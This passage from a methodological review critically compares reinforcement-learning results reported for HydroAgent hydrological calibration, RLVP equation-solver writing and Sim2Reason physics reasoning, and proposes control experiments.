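The three-way comparison shows that GRPO corrected a problem in the SFT-only model, which stopped after a few simulations. But the untuned model already ran about as many simulations as the final one, so part of GRPO's gain came from restoring behaviour that SFT had removed. The training data may explain why SFT removed it. Li and colleagues' main text describes whole calibration sessions, but the appendix describes fragments cut at each tool call, about 35 per session. A model trained on fragments gets few examples of completing a calibration.

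The gain over the untuned model is therefore better evidence of new skill than the gain over the SFT-only model. Even so, the policy may have learned which multiplier to change, or it may have learned to keep making valid tool calls until its turns ran out. A control run could keep the small rewards for tool calls but remove NSE from the reward. If that run scored as well as HydroAgent, the NSE reward would have contributed little to what the policy learned. Plotting each model's best NSE so far after each simulation would also show whether the trained policy improves faster or just starts from a better guess.

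### Larger models, experts and classical search

On the main test gauge, the best of the nine commercial models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, reached an NSE of 0.754. HydroAgent would rank fourth of the ten models with an NSE of 0.68 and seventh with 0.61. The untuned model scored 0.65, higher than five of the nine commercial models, so training does little to explain how a small model can compete with larger ones on this gauge.

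The comparison across all four gauges is less clear. Li and colleagues' abstract gives averages of 0.75 for Sonnet 4.6 and −0.16 for GPT-5.4, but these are also the two models' rounded scores on the main gauge alone, so they aren't a safe comparison for HydroAgent's average of 0.20.

The commercial models could also run more simulations. Each could try up to 10 parameter settings in each of 20 rounds, or 200 simulations per gauge, while HydroAgent used at most 17. HydroAgent might compare better if every model had the same number of simulations. Li and colleagues report how many rounds the commercial models used but not how many simulations. The benchmark used commercial models that were available in April 2026, and stronger ones have appeared since.

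The human reference of 0.85 comes from a hydrologist working with DREAM, an algorithm that samples many parameter sets to find the range compatible with the record. Li and colleagues do not report how many simulations that took. They mention SCE-UA and DDS, the two classical search algorithms described in the previous section, but ran neither. We therefore don't know whether HydroAgent beats an automatic search with the same number of CREST runs.

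Such a search would also show how well CREST can fit each river. Li and colleagues suggest that the low score on the largest basin reflects CREST's limits on heavily managed rivers. Yet they report that Claude Opus 4.7 matched the expert reference there, and in an appendix that no commercial model passed the satisfactory threshold on that gauge. A long DDS run could show whether −0.84 is close to the best possible score.

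A policy that only matches DDS could still be useful if it needs fewer simulations per basin. HydroAgent's training probably took 35,000 to 49,000 CREST runs, as estimated earlier. If 15 runs with the trained policy were as good as 1,000 runs of DDS, each new basin would need 985 fewer runs, and the runs saved would equal those used in training after 36 to 50 basins. A national forecasting service has far more gauges than that. The published scores don't show that the policy is this good, but running DDS with 15, 200 and 1,000 simulations on the same gauges, each with several random seeds, would test whether it is.

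### RLVP on familiar equations

Cai and colleagues tested their solver-writing models on 143 cases from the eight families of equations used in training. The cases varied the parameters, grids and starting conditions. Each model wrote eight programs per family. The table gives pass@1 and pass@8, the success rates for one program and for the best of eight.

| Model | pass@1 | pass@8 | Programs that ran |
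|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B, untuned | 0.00 | 0.00 | 17% |
| Qwen 7B after RLVP | 0.68 | 0.83 | 80% |
| Qwen 14B after RLVP | 0.89 | 0.97 | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.24 | 0.50 | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.23 | 0.47 | 74% |

The gap between 0.68 and 0.24 is too large to be sampling luck on these prompts. But no model could run its program, read an error message and try again, which is how engineers normally use such models. Claude's programs ran as often as the trained 7-billion-parameter model's, so most of the gap comes from programs that ran but gave an answer too far from the reference.

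Some of those answers may count as wrong only because the reference follows an unusual convention. On Darcy flow, all of Claude's programs ran and none passed. Cai and colleagues print a program from the trained 7-billion-parameter model that matches the hidden reference to rounding error. This program places the zero-valued wall a full cell from the nearest cell centre, but on a grid of cell centres the distance should be half a cell. For uniform ground in one dimension with 32 cells, this raises the solution by about 7% of its range, and a program fails if its error exceeds 1%. The reference must contain the same shift, so a solver with the wall in the right place would probably fail. The manufactured-solution test should have exposed this, so Cai and colleagues may have tested a version with a different boundary.

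Diffusion–sorption, the equation for a substance that diffuses and sticks to soil, shows a similar pattern. Cai and colleagues state that the concentration has zero slope at the right-hand edge. The best program from their 7-billion-parameter model instead keeps the concentration just beyond that edge close to zero, and its error against the reference is only 0.03%. If the prompt states the zero-slope condition, a model that follows it will probably fail. Again, all of Claude's programs ran, but none passed.

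Debugging would not fix these failures, because a model can't work out the reference's conventions without seeing the reference. The trained models learned those conventions from the solver bank and the reward. Without the two families, pass@1 is 0.65 for the trained 7-billion-parameter model and 0.32 for Claude, a smaller but still substantial advantage for the trained model.

Pass rates also depend on the error limit. On advection, the simplest family, the median error of the best of eight programs was between 0.013 and 0.014 for Claude and three other large models, just above the limit of 0.01. The trained models were more accurate on this family, with errors below 0.001, but a slightly looser limit would have given the larger models many more passes.

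Claude Sonnet 4.5 is also no longer current. HydroAgent's April 2026 benchmark already used Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and newer models have followed. Anyone repeating RLVP's comparison should use a current model, state the grid and boundary conventions in the prompt, and let the model test its code on cases of its own.

The bank of 71 working solvers is the equivalent of a classical optimiser for familiar equations. A script that looked up the equation's name and returned a suitable solver from the bank should pass nearly every case without training. A high score on these families therefore shows that the model can reliably reproduce known methods, but an engineer with access to the bank would gain little from the model.

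### RLVP on new equations

Another ten equations appeared in neither the solver bank nor the reinforcement-learning prompts, so a lookup would fail on them. For these equations, Cai and colleagues list the SFT results separately, which shows what GRPO added. Their table for familiar equations leaves out the SFT results.

| Model size | pass@1: untuned, SFT, RLVP | pass@8: untuned, SFT, RLVP |
|---|---|---|
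| 3 billion | 0.01, 0.03, 0.07 | 0.12, 0.15, 0.20 |
| 7 billion | 0.01, 0.04, 0.11 | 0.06, 0.28, 0.57 |
| 14 billion | 0.11, 0.14, 0.21 | 0.40, 0.60, 0.50 |

GRPO raised average pass@1 at every model size, but only a few equations accounted for the gains. For the 14-billion-parameter model, the entire gain came from Gray–Scott, which describes a reaction between two diffusing substances and closely resembles one of the training families. On the other nine equations, pass@1 averaged 0.12 both before and after GRPO. For the 3-billion-parameter model, the gain came from the heat equation, a training equation with the reaction term removed. Its average on the other nine fell from 0.03 to 0.01.

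The 7-billion-parameter model improved more broadly, on heat, two-dimensional advection, Cahn–Hilliard (which describes how mixtures separate) and advection–reaction–diffusion. Cai and colleagues attribute this to the model recombining numerical methods it learned on other equations. For advection–reaction–diffusion, it took a scheme it uses for Burgers' equation and added the missing terms. At least one of its eight programs solved every case.

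But the model failed every case of one-dimensional advection–diffusion, which is the same equation without the reaction term. After SFT alone, it had solved a third of those cases. If the model had learned to assemble solvers from separate terms, the shorter equation should have been easier. With only eight programs per equation, one or two can change the result, so this failure could be due to chance, but so could some of the successes.

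None of the trained models solved any case of Darcy–reaction, which adds a reaction to seepage through porous ground, or of Korteweg–De Vries, an equation for shallow-water waves. The untuned 7-billion-parameter model had solved 56% of the Korteweg–De Vries cases with at least one of its eight programs, so training removed an ability the model already had.

After GRPO, the 14-billion-parameter model's pass@1 rose, but its pass@8 fell from 0.60 to 0.50. GRPO makes successful programs more frequent, but it can also make a model's attempts more alike, so a method that appeared once in eight tries may disappear. An engineer who can use only one program would prefer the model after GRPO, but one who can test eight and recognise a good one might prefer the SFT model.

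Cai and colleagues report no results for commercial models on the ten new equations, so RLVP's advantage over Claude is established only for equations the smaller models trained on. They also don't describe any repeated training runs. The validity-only comparison covered earlier indicates that rewarding accuracy helps, but another control is needed to separate the effect of GRPO from the effect of the verifier's information. The trainer could sample the same number of programs (204,800) from the SFT model, keep those with the highest rewards, and fine-tune on them. If that worked equally well, the benefit would come more from the simulator's scores than from GRPO.

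### From simulated scenes to exam questions

Sim2Reason requires a wider kind of transfer, from training on random mechanical scenes to solving physics problems written for people. Prabhudesai and colleagues tested this transfer on 77 mechanics questions from the International Physics Olympiad, none of which they used in training.

| Model | Before | After GRPO-style training | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
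| Qwen2.5 3B | 5.7% | 13.2% | 7.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 10.7% | 15.1% | 4.4 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 16.1% | 20.5% | 4.4 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 19.8% | 25.2% | 5.4 |
| Qwen3 30B | 35.6% | 40.0% | 4.4 |

Prabhudesai and colleagues claim gains of 5 to 10 points across model sizes in their abstract, but only two of the five models gained at least 5. A gain of 4.4 points is between three and four questions out of 77. At 25% accuracy, the standard error of one score on 77 questions is about 5 points. Comparing results on the same questions before and after training reduces that uncertainty, but they give no confidence intervals. The fact that all five models improved is more convincing than any single gain, and all five also improved on 512 textbook problems, by 1.8 to 7.6 points.

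Unlike HydroAgent and RLVP, Sim2Reason applies reinforcement learning to an instruction-tuned model without an imitation stage first, so the gain is easier to attribute to reinforcement learning on simulated questions. A separate 32-billion-parameter model, fine-tuned on 200,000 answers from stronger models, gained 2 points on simulated questions but lost 3.9 on the olympiad. The comparison favours reinforcement learning, which used only about 6,400 questions, but the two methods also differed in the answers they learned from and in the amount of data.

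It is harder to establish how much of the gain comes from learning physics. The 32-billion model also improved by 4.4 points on a general mathematics test, MATH 500, and for the one model whose response lengths Prabhudesai and colleagues plot, longer answers went with higher accuracy. Some of the gain may therefore come from longer and more careful calculation. To test this, they trained the 3-billion model on ordinary mathematics problems with the same kind of reinforcement learning. It reached 10.0% on the olympiad, a gain 58% as large as the one from simulated physics. Mixing the two sets gave 10.4%, below the 13.2% from simulated physics alone. The physics data probably adds something, but the difference between 10.0% and 13.2% is only about two and a half questions.

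Scores on simulated questions also become less informative once a model has trained on such questions. Prabhudesai and colleagues propose the simulator as a benchmark because, across models, accuracy on simulated questions had a rank correlation of 0.79 with accuracy on olympiad questions. But their trained 32-billion-parameter model scores higher than Qwen3 30B, which was not trained on simulated questions, on simulated numerical questions (21.9% to 14.8%) and lower on the olympiad (25.2% to 35.6%). The simulated score can help compare models that never trained on such questions, but it overstates the progress of one that did.

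When training has two stages, it is harder to tell which one produced a gain. Suppose imitation training on simulated scenes raised a test score by 7 points and later reinforcement learning with GRPO added 0.1. Someone who saw only the starting and final scores could easily credit reinforcement learning with the whole gain, so a two-stage study needs to report the score after each stage. The 0.1-point gain wouldn't prove that GRPO is useless for such tasks, since the model might already have learned most of what it could from the scenes during imitation training.
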